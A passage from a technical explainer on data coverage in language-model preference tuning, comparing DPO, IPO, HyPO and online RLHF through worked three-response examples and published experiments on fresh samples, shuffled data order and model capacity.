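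Any claim about coverage therefore has to specify the policy. The pairs cover the target policy if they include the responses the developer wants, and the current policy if they include what the model now tends to write, including its mistakes. Global coverage requires a single bound $\kappa_{\mathrm{glo}}$ that holds for every possible policy. Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, this requires $\mu(y \mid x) \ge 1/\kappa_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every response. Partial coverage requires a bound only for some policies, such as those within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

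Language models don't have global coverage in any useful sense. They give every string a nonzero probability, so $\kappa_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is finite if the data were sampled from the reference policy. But a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 1/2 has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $\kappa_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{30}$.

### Two policies with the same loss

This example uses $\beta = 1$, three responses A, B and C, and a dataset in which A is preferred to B in every pair. The table gives the reference policy and two policies, $P$ and $Q$, that DPO might produce.

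| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| $P$ | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Implicit reward under $P$ | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 |
| $Q$ | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Implicit reward under $Q$ | −1.73 | −3.11 | 2.20 |

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B, which is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ under both policies, so both have a loss of $-\log\sigma(\log 4) = -\log 0.8 = 0.223$. Yet $P$ usually gives the preferred answer, while $Q$ gives C nine times out of ten. Any policy in which A is four times as probable as B has the same loss.

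Since the labels are unanimous, 0.223 is not the minimum, and further training would widen the gap between A and B. The ambiguity would remain, because the loss doesn't depend on C at any size of gap. If A won only 80% of the comparisons, $P$ and $Q$ would both be exact minimisers, with a loss of 0.500.

Now suppose that C is a terrible answer and the developer wants something close to (0.8, 0.2, 0). The pairs contain A and B equally often, so they cover this target very well, with a coefficient of 1.6. For $Q$ the coefficient is infinite, which means that the pairs do not cover it. DPO can go wrong here even though the dataset contains everything the developer wants the model to write, because it does not contain C, the response that the model drifted towards.

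If we sample pairs of responses from $Q$, the labeller sees C in 99% of them. In 81% of pairs both responses are C and there is nothing to rank, but in 18% C appears with A or B. A single label that prefers A to C has a DPO loss of 3.94 under $Q$ and 0.49 under $P$, so the two policies no longer have equal loss, and gradient descent lowers the probability of C.

Pairs from the reference policy would also have worked, because it gives C 10% of the time, so 18% of pairs would compare C with another answer. Sampling from the current policy works better when the model has drifted towards an answer that used to be rare. If the reference policy gave C only once in 100,000 samples, a thousand pairs from it would have about a 2% chance of including C, while a policy that now favours C would produce it right away.

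On-policy data have a coverage coefficient of 1 for the current policy by construction, but this isn't guaranteed for the target policy. A good answer that the model almost never writes will still be rare in the new pairs. Sampling from the model therefore finds its common errors more reliably than it finds better answers.

### Why online RLHF can need less coverage than DPO

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about this kind of example. They assume that the responses come from the reference policy and that true rewards are bounded. They also assume that DPO's implicit rewards match the true rewards on the data with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, which is about as much accuracy as supervised learning can offer. They prove that if global coverage fails, some policy meets this accuracy condition and still scores $-\infty$ on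 the KL-penalised objective.

The proof uses three responses, the third of which the reference policy never gives. If a policy's implicit rewards for the first two are too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, their probabilities are $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ times what they should be, and the missing probability goes to the third response. With reward errors of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the third response gets 63% of the probability. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

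The theorem describes a worst case. The score of $-\infty$ comes from the KL term, which is infinite only because the reference policy gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, and a real language model never does that. The theorem shows only that a bad solution exists, not that gradient descent reaches it. Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is sufficient to keep DPO's shortfall from the optimum to at most order $\kappa_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

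Online RLHF has a better guarantee. Its reward model comes from the same offline pairs, but the policy trains on its own samples, and the KL penalty applies to those samples. If the reward model's outputs always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the final policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The data then need to cover only the policies inside this KL ball. The shortfall is at most of order $\kappa_{\mathrm{ball}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa_{\mathrm{ball}}$ is the largest coefficient of any policy in the ball and never exceeds $\kappa_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

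The limit on how much probability RLHF can give to C in the A/B/C example comes largely from the bound on rewards, and it weakens as $\beta$ shrinks. Suppose that a reward model has learned the correct gap of 1.39 between A and B, and that its outputs must lie between −1 and 1. In the worst case, it scores B at −1, A at 0.39 and C at 1. With $\beta = 1$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective then gives C 25% of the time, whereas the DPO loss allows any share below 100%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same reward model leads to 99% C. Song and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty that a policy can have a modest KL divergence from the reference policy even when the two assign enormously different probabilities to some response. For example, a policy can stay within a KL of 1 of the reference policy while producing, 10% of the time, a response that the reference policy produces 22,000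 times less often.

Song and colleagues' theorem concerns the benefit of applying a bounded reward and a KL penalty to the policy's own samples. It does not address replacing offline preference data with on-policy preference data, because nobody labels new responses in the RLHF procedure they analyse. They leave methods that do collect new labels, including Guo and colleagues' method, to future work.

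Not every offline method needs global coverage. Song and colleagues cite earlier work showing that coverage of the target alone is enough for a method with explicit pessimism, which in effect treats a response as bad unless there is evidence in the data that it is good. That method takes too much computation to run on language models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) offers a practical offline algorithm with the same type of guarantee, based on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. A different regulariser may therefore fix some failures that seem to come from a shortage of data.

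### A test with old pairs and unlabelled samples

The analysis suggests that adding a KL penalty to the loss could repair DPO without new labels. $P$ and $Q$ have the same DPO loss, but their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.17 and 1.78, so even a small penalty would favour $P$. Among all policies with the same ratio of A to B, the divergence is smallest when C has about 12% of the probability, which is close to $P$. Estimating the divergence requires samples from the current policy, but nobody has to rank them.

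Song and colleagues call the resulting method hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). At each step it computes the DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs and draws fresh responses from the policy to estimate a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$. They tested it on TL;DR summarisation with two Pythia models, using three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model and method | Win rate (%) | KL from reference |
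|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

The preference pairs are the same in both arms, so new preference information can't explain the gain. The fall in KL is what one would expect if DPO had let probability drift to responses outside the data. But the on-policy samples may not have been essential, because both arms used $\beta = 0.05$ and a larger $\beta$ might also have kept the DPO model closer to its starting point. The smaller model's win rates are also close enough that, with three seeds, chance could explain much of the difference.

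For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test scored out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. This comparison is weaker than the one on summaries because the HyPO run also had a length penalty and the DPO run did not. HyPO took 18 hours to train, and DPO took three.

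HyPO's win rate on summaries remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward function may generalise better than the one implicit in a DPO policy. If so, coverage would be only part of the reason online RLHF does well.

### Coverage depends on how the model generalises

DPO often works on language models even though its data cannot include every possible response. This is because responses share parameters, so training on one changes the probability of others.

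In the A/B/C example, suppose the model can adjust only one parameter $\theta$, and multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{\theta s}$, with a fixed score $s$ of 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. The scores might measure how formal each answer is. If A wins 80% of its comparisons with B, the only minimiser is $\theta = \log 4$, which gives A 47%, B 12% and C 42%. The same pairs that did not constrain C's probability before now determine it exactly. Whether 42% is a good value depends on whether the labeller's reward rises with $s$.

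Song and colleagues simulated both situations. In one, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the 10,000 labelled pairs used only 50 of the responses. DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In the other, 500 responses had no features in common, and the labelled pairs used only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about the quality of those responses.

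A fall in the probability of the preferred responses does not by itself mean that preference tuning has failed. The responses alone also can't show whether a dataset has adequate coverage, because coverage also depends on which responses the model treats as similar.

### How each round can improve the next

The theory closest to the data swap takes shared features as its starting point. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study policies of the form

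$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of each response, and the parameters $\theta$ have length at most $R$. They call this a linear softmax class. The one-parameter model above belongs to it.

Kim and colleagues measure coverage by features rather than by individual responses. For each direction in feature space, they divide the variance of responses under the target policy by the variance under the sampling policy, and the coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios. In the one-parameter example, pairs of A and B have a coefficient of 1.8 for the policy that gives C 42% of the time, even though no pair contains C.

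Let $\kappa_*(r)$ be the largest such coefficient among sampling policies whose parameters lie within a distance $r$ of the target's. It is at most $e^{2r}$, so it approaches 1 as $r$ approaches 0.

The first result is a limit on offline learning. Suppose that a learner receives $n$ labelled pairs from $\pi_0$. Leaving aside factors that depend on the number of features, every method has some target for which its expected parameter error is at least of order

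$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_*(R)}{n}}.$$

This applies to any way of using the pairs, so fitting a reward model to them doesn't avoid it. More pairs from the same source reduce the error, but each one is less informative because $\pi_0$ has poor coverage. The bound is again a worst case, since the proof uses a starting policy that is badly matched to the possible targets.

On-policy DPO can escape this limit. Kim and colleagues analyse a version with iterative rounds of $n$ pairs, in which the learner minimises the DPO loss on the latest batch alone and the reference policy is always $\pi_0$. If $r_k$ bounds the distance to the target after round $k$, then with high probability

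$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{a\,\kappa_*(r_k)}{n},$$

where $a$ collects the remaining constants and a logarithmic factor. A better policy has better coverage of the target, so its samples are more informative, and the next policy is better still.

To illustrate how quickly this can work, suppose that $\kappa_*(r) = e^{2r}$, the starting distance is 3, and the batch size gives $r_{k+1} = 0.07\,e^{r_k}$. The bound falls from 3 to 1.41, 0.29, 0.093, 0.077 and then 0.076, where noise in the labels makes it level off. Taking all five batches from the starting policy would give 0.63 by the same formula. If each batch were a ninth of the size, the first step would give 4.2, which is worse than the starting distance, so the argument would show no improvement.

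The theorem therefore requires each batch to have at least order $\kappa_*(R)$ pairs, because the first batch comes from $\pi_0$ and has all of its shortcomings. Above this threshold, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor of order $R/\sqrt{n}$. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, an offline learner needs at least order $\kappa_*(R)/\epsilon^2$ labels, while on-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $\kappa_*(R)\log(R/\epsilon)$. With $\kappa_*(R) = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions equal 1,000,000 for the offline learner and about 39,000 for on-policy DPO.

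These figures describe how the requirements scale and shouldn't be read as sample sizes. The bound for on-policy DPO contains a factor of $52e^{4\beta R}$, which is nearly 3,000 even when $\beta R = 1$, and further factors for the number of features. Kim and colleagues state the comparison for $\beta$ of order $1/R$, which amounts to assuming bounded rewards.

They also describe a sampler that reaches the target in two rounds, whatever the coverage of $\pi_0$. Half of its data come from the current policy. The other half come from a fixed distribution, designed in advance so that the samples vary in every direction the features allow. This second half can be prepared entirely offline. On this theory, the value of a response depends on how much its label reveals about the target, not on whether the model wrote it. But the design requires a known, fixed set of features, which a developer who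 trains all the weights of a network doesn't have.

### Experiments on coverage improvement

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy DPO on TL;DR, training a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs labelled by a larger Pythia reward model. The on-policy arm trained on new pairs in each of five rounds, while the off-policy arm made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Over five repeated runs, the on-policy models kept improving, but the off-policy models levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

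As in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the comparison isolates the gradual shift, and both arms use the same labeller. However, the on-policy arm received five times as many distinct labelled pairs, whereas the theorem compares learners with equal numbers of labels. A matching experiment would give the off-policy arm five fresh batches drawn from the starting model. Without that control, the decline after the first pass could be ordinary overfitting to a small dataset.

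The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with one reward model labelling both arms. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0 to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 after one, two and three on-policy rounds, and to 41.3 after three off-policy passes. Off-policy training thus gained about 70% as much as on-policy training, and it scored higher on some other tests, including TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5).

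The steady rise over three rounds fits the theory, but more labels and more training could produce the same curve. Testing for the threshold would be more informative. If coverage improvement is the mechanism and the starting policy is far from the target, on-policy rounds with very small batches should fail to improve the policy, while the same total number of labels in larger batches should succeed. Kim and colleagues kept the set-up fixed across rounds, so their experiments do not test this.

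### The assumptions behind the theorems

Kim and colleagues assume that the linear softmax class contains the target policy and that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with exactly the rewards that define the target. They note that with any other labeller, training would converge to that labeller's preferences. They also assume that each round reaches the exact minimum of the DPO loss. This is reasonable in their setting because the loss is convex in $\theta$, but it is not convex in the weights of a neural network. Song and colleagues similarly assume that DPO is accurate on its data, which a model with too little capacity or a failed training run might never achieve.

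These assumptions rule out limited capacity, failed optimisation and bad labels. Under them, the theorems show that poor coverage can be enough to make offline training fail, and that fresh samples can be enough to correct it. Someone interpreting a data swap has to reason in the opposite direction, from the improvement to the claim that nothing except coverage was wrong. The theorems can't support that inference because they assume its conclusion. If the class does not contain the target, Kim and colleagues say only that their bounds gain an additional error term, and the size of that term may depend on which responses the model trains on.

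## The same responses in a different order: a direct test of coverage

A data swap changes both which responses a model trains on and when it sees them. In an online run, the model trains on its own weak responses first and its better ones later. To separate these two changes, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them. The new model received the same responses and labels as the online model, so it should have done about as well if fresh samples help by filling gaps in the data. It did clearly worse on every task, with one likely exception.

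### Two arms with the same source of labels

The experiment uses four public datasets of paired responses: TL;DR summaries, two Anthropic sets of comparisons (one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness), and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. Human raters are too slow to label every step of an online run, so Tang and colleagues simulated them. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels, used this "golden" model to relabel all the original pairs, and treated its labels as correct.

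Both arms start from the relabelled pairs. In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters trains on them directly. In the online arm, a second preference model of the same size trains on them first, and this "proxy" then labels the new pairs that the policy samples at every step. The online policy therefore gets no preference information from outside the original dataset, and it trains on labels that include the proxy's mistakes. An online learner's advantage is less surprising in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner can observe the true reward.

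Both arms use the same IPO loss and the same frozen SFT model as the reference policy. The standard run lasts 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, and its regularisation strength corresponds to $\tau = 0.1$, which gives $h_\theta$ a target of 5. Tang and colleagues trained the SFT model to imitate both responses of every pair in all four datasets. The offline pairs therefore resemble the starting policy's own samples, and the comparison mostly concerns the policy's gradual shift during training.

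Policies trained on imperfect labels tend to improve at first and then get worse, as they learn to exploit the labeller's errors. A comparison at a fixed training step could therefore compare one arm at its peak with another well past its peak. Tang and colleagues instead measured each checkpoint's KL divergence from the SFT model and compared win rates at equal KL. They computed the win rates on 2,048 training prompts, using the golden model to judge each checkpoint's responses against those of a fixed policy that had trained online with the golden model as labeller.

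At equal KL, online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin on summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. Tuning can't explain this, because the offline results pool runs with three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and two training lengths, while the online arm used a single setting. The online policies also didn't win simply by moving further from the SFT model.

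The simulated raters limit the result. A network can probably learn another network's choices more easily than people's, which would make the proxy unusually accurate and help the online arm. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled setting may distort how hard reward modelling is.

### Replaying the online run

Before shuffling the saved pairs, Tang and colleagues checked that replaying them in their original order reproduces the online run. It should, because the starting weights, the loss and the sequence of batches are identical. The training statistics agreed to within about 0.1% for most of the run, and the final policies performed similarly. Getting this match took care, because the learning curves diverged drastically when the same text was split into different tokens or when one or two batches were missing.

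They then shuffled the pairs and trained again from the SFT model. The online and shuffled runs differ in the order of the data, but they have the same labeller, distinct pairs, quality gaps within pairs and response lengths, and both keep the reference policy fixed. This comparison therefore removes most of the confounds in a data swap.

The shuffled runs barely improved on ordinary offline training and remained well below the online run. Tang and colleagues again pooled several learning rates and regularisation strengths for the shuffled arm, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They present the result as curves of win rate against KL, so the claim that most of the gap remains is an estimate from those curves rather than a measured share.

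The comparison with ordinary offline training is harder to interpret than the comparison with the online run, because the proxy labeled the shuffled pairs while the golden model labeled the offline pairs. The new responses may have helped a little while the worse labels hurt, which would hide some of the benefit of broader coverage.

### Where the order mattered less

On Chat Arena, the shuffled runs came much closer to the online run. Tang and colleagues accept that order may matter less there, as long as the coverage is right. This dataset also had one of the smaller gaps between online and offline training, so there was less of a difference for shuffling to reveal.

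Changing the loss made a bigger difference. The best-of-2 loss discards the rejected response and raises the log-probability of the preferred one, as supervised fine-tuning would. With this loss, online training still beat ordinary offline training on the other datasets, but the shuffled runs matched the online run quite well. The pooled responses therefore seem to account for the gap with this loss, and their order adds little.

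One possible reason is that the two losses treat unlikely responses differently. Best-of-2 makes the preferred response more probable even if the current policy almost never gives it. IPO only sets the gap between two responses, and if both are rare under the current policy, the pair gives little information about what the policy usually writes. Another possibility is that the policy didn't move far during training, in which case its early and late responses were similar and shuffling them would do little harm. Tang and colleagues note that the match holds within the range of KL that best-of-2 training reached.

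Tang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy model. For each size, they took the 90th percentile of win rates across runs and divided it by the online figure. On two of the three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank substantially as the policies grew. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly, and the results for Chat Arena were unclear.

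A small policy may lack the capacity to fit pairs from every stage of a run at once, while online training only requires it to fit the current ones. That would explain why shuffling hurt larger policies less. But the larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so their online runs may have produced a less varied pool of responses. The 3-billion-parameter policies reached their best win rates at a KL similar to the smaller policies', which is some evidence against this second explanation, although KL values are not strictly comparable across sizes. In either case, a result from 770-million-parameter models in 2024 may overstate how much order matters for much larger ones.

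Finally, the pairs don't have to be in exactly the right order. When Tang and colleagues varied the amount of shuffling, performance fell only once the shuffling became substantial. Similarly, Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the sampler every 100 steps was enough on mathematics. *Humanline* reports that, for online DPO on general instructions, sampling once every 32 steps worked best and sampling at every step gave worse results.

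### Pooled coverage and the match to the current policy

Let $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{T-1}$ be the policies that wrote the batches of an online run. The pool of all their responses has the distribution

$$\bar\mu(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_t(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{T},$$

so its coverage coefficient $\kappa_{\bar\mu}(\pi_t)$ is at most $T$ for every policy along the way. In a run of 4,000 steps, no response can be more than 4,000 times as common under one of these policies as in the pool. For the final policy the figure is usually far better. If the policy barely changes over the last tenth of the run, the coefficient is about 10. An ordinary offline dataset comes with no such guarantee.

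None of these quantities depends on order. The definition Song and colleagues use compares a policy with a fixed distribution, so shuffling the data doesn't change any policy's coefficient. In that sense, Tang and colleagues are right that the shuffled data have the same coverage.

However, the model trained on the shuffled pairs soon differs from every policy in the online run, so the pool may not cover the responses it gives. If it becomes more likely to give a response that none of the online policies ever gave, the pool has no label for that response to correct it. An online run would soon sample the response and have it labelled.

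"Coverage" can therefore mean two things. Pooled coverage is whether the right responses appear anywhere in the dataset. The step-by-step match is whether each batch in a run resembles what the policy would write at that moment. Online training provides both, and shuffling removes the match while preserving pooled coverage for any fixed policy. For the IPO loss and small policies, the experiment is good evidence against pooled coverage as the main explanation. It is not evidence against the match, which is closer to the changing coverage that Kim and colleagues analyse.

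We can still attribute an improvement to coverage if we define coverage as the match between the data and the current policy, but the claim then has different practical implications. A developer could fix poor pooled coverage by collecting a wider variety of pairs once and training on them offline, but no fixed dataset will solve a poor match, because the policy keeps changing during training.

Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to coverage. A run that fully minimises the average loss over a pool should give the same policy in any order if there is only one minimum. But online training uses each pair once and doesn't minimise that average, and the effects of the last pairs have the least time to be overwritten. A shuffled run may therefore do worse because some of the poor responses from early in the online run now come near the end, because a small model can't fit the whole pool,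 or because gradient descent takes a worse path.

The IPO loss adds a complication, because its minimiser depends on which policy the pairs come from. In the three-answer example with $\tau = 0.1$, the exact minimiser gives the good answer G 89% of the time if the pairs come from the reference policy. If they always come from the current policy, training settles at 97%. If half of the draws come from the reference policy and half from that final policy, the minimiser gives G only 90% of the time, even though the pool includes every answer. Most of the final policy's pairs contain two copies of G and leave nothing to rank, so the reference policy's pairs largely determine the result.

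Comparing policies at equal KL removes most of this effect. In the example, lowering $\tau$ to about 0.07 gives the minimiser for the mixed pool the same KL as the online policy, and G then also reaches 97%. A change in IPO's target is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap that Tang and colleagues found. Repeating the experiment with DPO would still be a cleaner test, because DPO's target doesn't depend on the sampler under the usual assumptions.

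### Pairs from the finished model

If early responses make the shuffled pool worse for training, a dataset with only late responses should work better. Tang and colleagues tested this by sampling both responses of every pair from the final online policy, which had a high win rate. The golden model labelled the pairs, and they trained a new policy on them offline for 20,000 steps, starting from the SFT model. The new policy improved only slightly on the SFT model, and its win rate stayed low.

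These pairs cover the final policy perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, yet training on them produced a far worse policy. Coverage of a good target is therefore not enough for IPO. In theory, the loss should yield a policy that improves on whichever policy wrote the data, provided that every response has some chance of appearing in the data. Tang and colleagues suggest that this condition fails in practice.

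The effect is the same as in the three-answer example, where pairs that compared only G with M left the bad answer B at 49%. Supervised fine-tuning on G and M would have raised both and eliminated B.

Experiments with that kind of training show the opposite result. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved the responses from a 1,000-step reinforcement-learning run on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained the starting model to imitate only the last batch, including both correct and incorrect responses. On logic puzzles, the starting model's average gap to the run's final model fell from 71.9 points to 0.9. Whether a finished model's responses are sufficient data thus depends on the loss used to train on them.

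Tang and colleagues also built pairs from different stages of the online run. One dataset paired the SFT model's responses with those of the policy at step 800, and another paired step 800 with step 4,000. The better and worse responses may differ sharply in both datasets, but only the first includes responses typical of the SFT model, where training starts. Training on the first dataset gave clearly better results than training on the second, but did not consistently beat training on the original pairs, in which both responses resemble SFT samples. A dataset should therefore include the starting model's own responses, so that training can at least take a good first step away from them.

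*3D-Properties* (2024) tested a related question with DPO on mathematics problems. The preferred and rejected responses could each come from either the model itself or an outside dataset. Training was most stable and most successful when the model had written both.

### Good classifiers that write worse responses

A policy trained with IPO can also act as a classifier by picking whichever of two responses has the larger log-probability relative to the SFT model. Tang and colleagues used this to test whether online training performs better because its proxy preference model classifies pairs more accurately. The proxy models were more accurate than policies of the same size, scoring 70% to 90% on their training pairs, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies.

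But accuracy did not predict the quality of a policy's responses. The online policies classified the original pairs correctly less than half the time, but produced better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Offline training was working as the loss intends, since accuracy on the pairs was rising, so a falling loss on a fixed dataset is poor evidence that a model's responses are getting better.

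Every run, including the online ones, also made the preferred responses in the original dataset less probable, and the drop was largest in the offline runs. Accuracy could still rise because training lowered the probability of the rejected responses even more.

No policy in the experiment could rank its own samples significantly better than chance. An exact minimiser of the IPO loss would rank them correctly if the golden model's preferences put all responses in a consistent order. So neither arm was close to the theoretical solution, which is a reason to take optimisation and capacity seriously as causes.

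### Later experiments on order

The gap between online and offline training has since appeared in other fields. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations on one test protein, online DPO reached a mean structural similarity of 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Because this comparison changes where the samples come from, it reproduces the gap but doesn't test the effect of their order.

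Two later experiments test order, though with logs from reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Sheng and colleagues trained the starting model to imitate all the saved responses, taking one training step per batch. In the original order, the new model followed the online run's learning curve to within about a point on average. In random order it levelled off below that curve, and in reverse order it did worst. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the reversed run rose from 57% to 70% within 100 steps, because the best responses came first, then fell back to 57% as it trained on earlier batches.

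Imitation moves the model towards the policy that generated the current batch. A model trained on the batches in order ends up close to the final policy, while one trained on them shuffled ends up close to an average of all the policies in the run. Recency alone can therefore produce Sheng and colleagues' result.

In *Replay, Don't Resample*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter model on the logs of three expert models, which had learned mathematics, web-style search and database queries by reinforcement learning. Shuffling the 300 logged steps lowered the average score by 3.8 points when the model imitated all responses and by 2.6 when it imitated only the correct ones. The 2.6-point drop suggests that the best-of-2 exception doesn't extend to every loss that imitates good responses. Using less data did much less damage than shuffling. Keeping 24 of every 64 prompts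 lowered the full method's score by 0.2 points.

The full method also pulls the model towards the final experts' predictions at every step. With this pull, shuffling lowered performance by only 0.6 points, even though the shuffled model's probabilities still differed considerably from those of the policies that wrote its training data. Yue and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the constant pull, which a shuffled log otherwise lacks. In their setting, the mismatch between the model and those policies apparently did less harm than the lack of a consistent pull towards the final experts.

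Recency probably doesn't explain the results of Tang and colleagues very well. If their shuffled runs had failed only because early responses appeared late, pairs from the final policy should have solved the problem, but they hardly helped. Old responses also aren't always harmful late in training. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's scores on the student's own responses. Adding responses from the initial policy late in training raised the students' accuracy at two length limits, compared with training on current responses alone. In a separate test of order, however, students did better when they trained on the initial policy's responses before current ones than when they trained in the opposite order, on all eight benchmarks at one shorter limit and on seven at another. That test changed more than the order, because the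 students generated new current responses in each condition.

To separate the effect of order from the effect of match, an experiment needs a learner that receives the original sequence but has a different policy from the one that generated it. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which inspired Tang and colleagues' control, did this with pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent played, and the passive agent started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agents generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for their partners. After long training, the two agents favoured different actions in more than 75% of situations on average, so the passive agent had little evidence about the moves it would make itself.

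In another version, the passive agent began as a copy of a trained player and learned from games that the frozen original continued to play. Its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the decline to narrow data combined with neural networks that generalise wrongly from them. The result may not fully apply to preference training, which doesn't estimate the value of each action as their agents do. But it does show that receiving data in the right order doesn't prevent a decline once the learner behaves differently from the player that generates the data.

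How much a mismatch hurts also depends on the training rule. In distillation, *AsyncOPD* (2026) finds that one direction of the KL divergence works fairly well with outdated samples, while the other does not. *GAC* (2026) compares reinforcement learning methods that use responses from an outdated policy. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, existing methods scored 4 to 5 points below on-policy training, which reached 53.8%. A modified update rule reached 53.7% with outdated responses.

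## Capacity limits that new data can hide

If a model does better after training on new data, the old run had not reached the limit of the model's capacity. But the model's policy class, the set of policies its parameters can express, may still be too small to include the policy the developer wants. New pairs can then raise the reward a great deal without removing that limit. A larger model trained on the old pairs might also have improved, and the researcher would then have blamed capacity.

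### Changing the data or the model in a three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The reference policy produces each a third of the time, so its expected reward is 1.00. Training uses DPO with $\beta = 1$ and enough Bradley-Terry labels that the recorded win rates equal the true ones. Response a beats b 73% of the time, c beats a 73%, and c beats b 88%.

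The restricted model has a single trainable parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \exp(\theta\,\phi(y)), \qquad \phi(a) = 1,\; \phi(b) = 0,\; \phi(c) = -1.$$

A positive $\theta$ puts the responses in the order a, b, c, and a negative one reverses it. Response b is always in the middle, so no value of $\theta$ gives the true order c, a, b. The unrestricted model has a separate logit for each response, and all three logits start at zero.

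When the data contain only pairs of a and b, the restricted model's loss is lowest when the implicit reward of a exceeds that of b by the true gap of 1. The model's gap is $\theta$, so $\theta = 1$. This makes a the most common response and c, the best one, rare. In the unrestricted model, the loss on the same pairs depends only on the difference between the logits of a and b. Gradient descent moves these logits by equal amounts in opposite directions, to 0.5 and −0.5, and leaves the logit of c at zero.

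**All pairs equally often.** Sampling from the starting policy and discarding identical pairs gives this mix. The restricted model now has to fit three gaps with one parameter. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives

$$[\sigma(1) - \sigma(\theta)] + [\sigma(-2) - \sigma(\theta)] + 2\,[\sigma(-1) - \sigma(2\theta)] = 0.$$

Each bracket is the true probability that the first response wins minus the model's probability, for the pairs a-b, b-c and a-c in that order. The last bracket is doubled because the gap between a and c changes twice as fast with $\theta$. The equation simplifies to $\sigma(\theta) + \sigma(2\theta) = 0.694$, so $\theta \approx -0.43$. The unrestricted model can match all three gaps exactly, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^2$.

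| Model | Pairs | Probabilities of a, b, c | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restricted | a-b only | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Restricted | All | 0.205, 0.314, 0.481 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Unrestricted | a-b only | 0.507, 0.186, 0.307 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Unrestricted | All | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

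A developer who trains the restricted model on a-b pairs gets 0.85, which is worse than not training at all. A researcher who then changes only the pairs gets 1.17 and concludes that the data caused the failure. Another who changes only the model gets 1.12 and concludes that limited capacity caused it. Each has fairly tested one factor, but neither result rules out the other.

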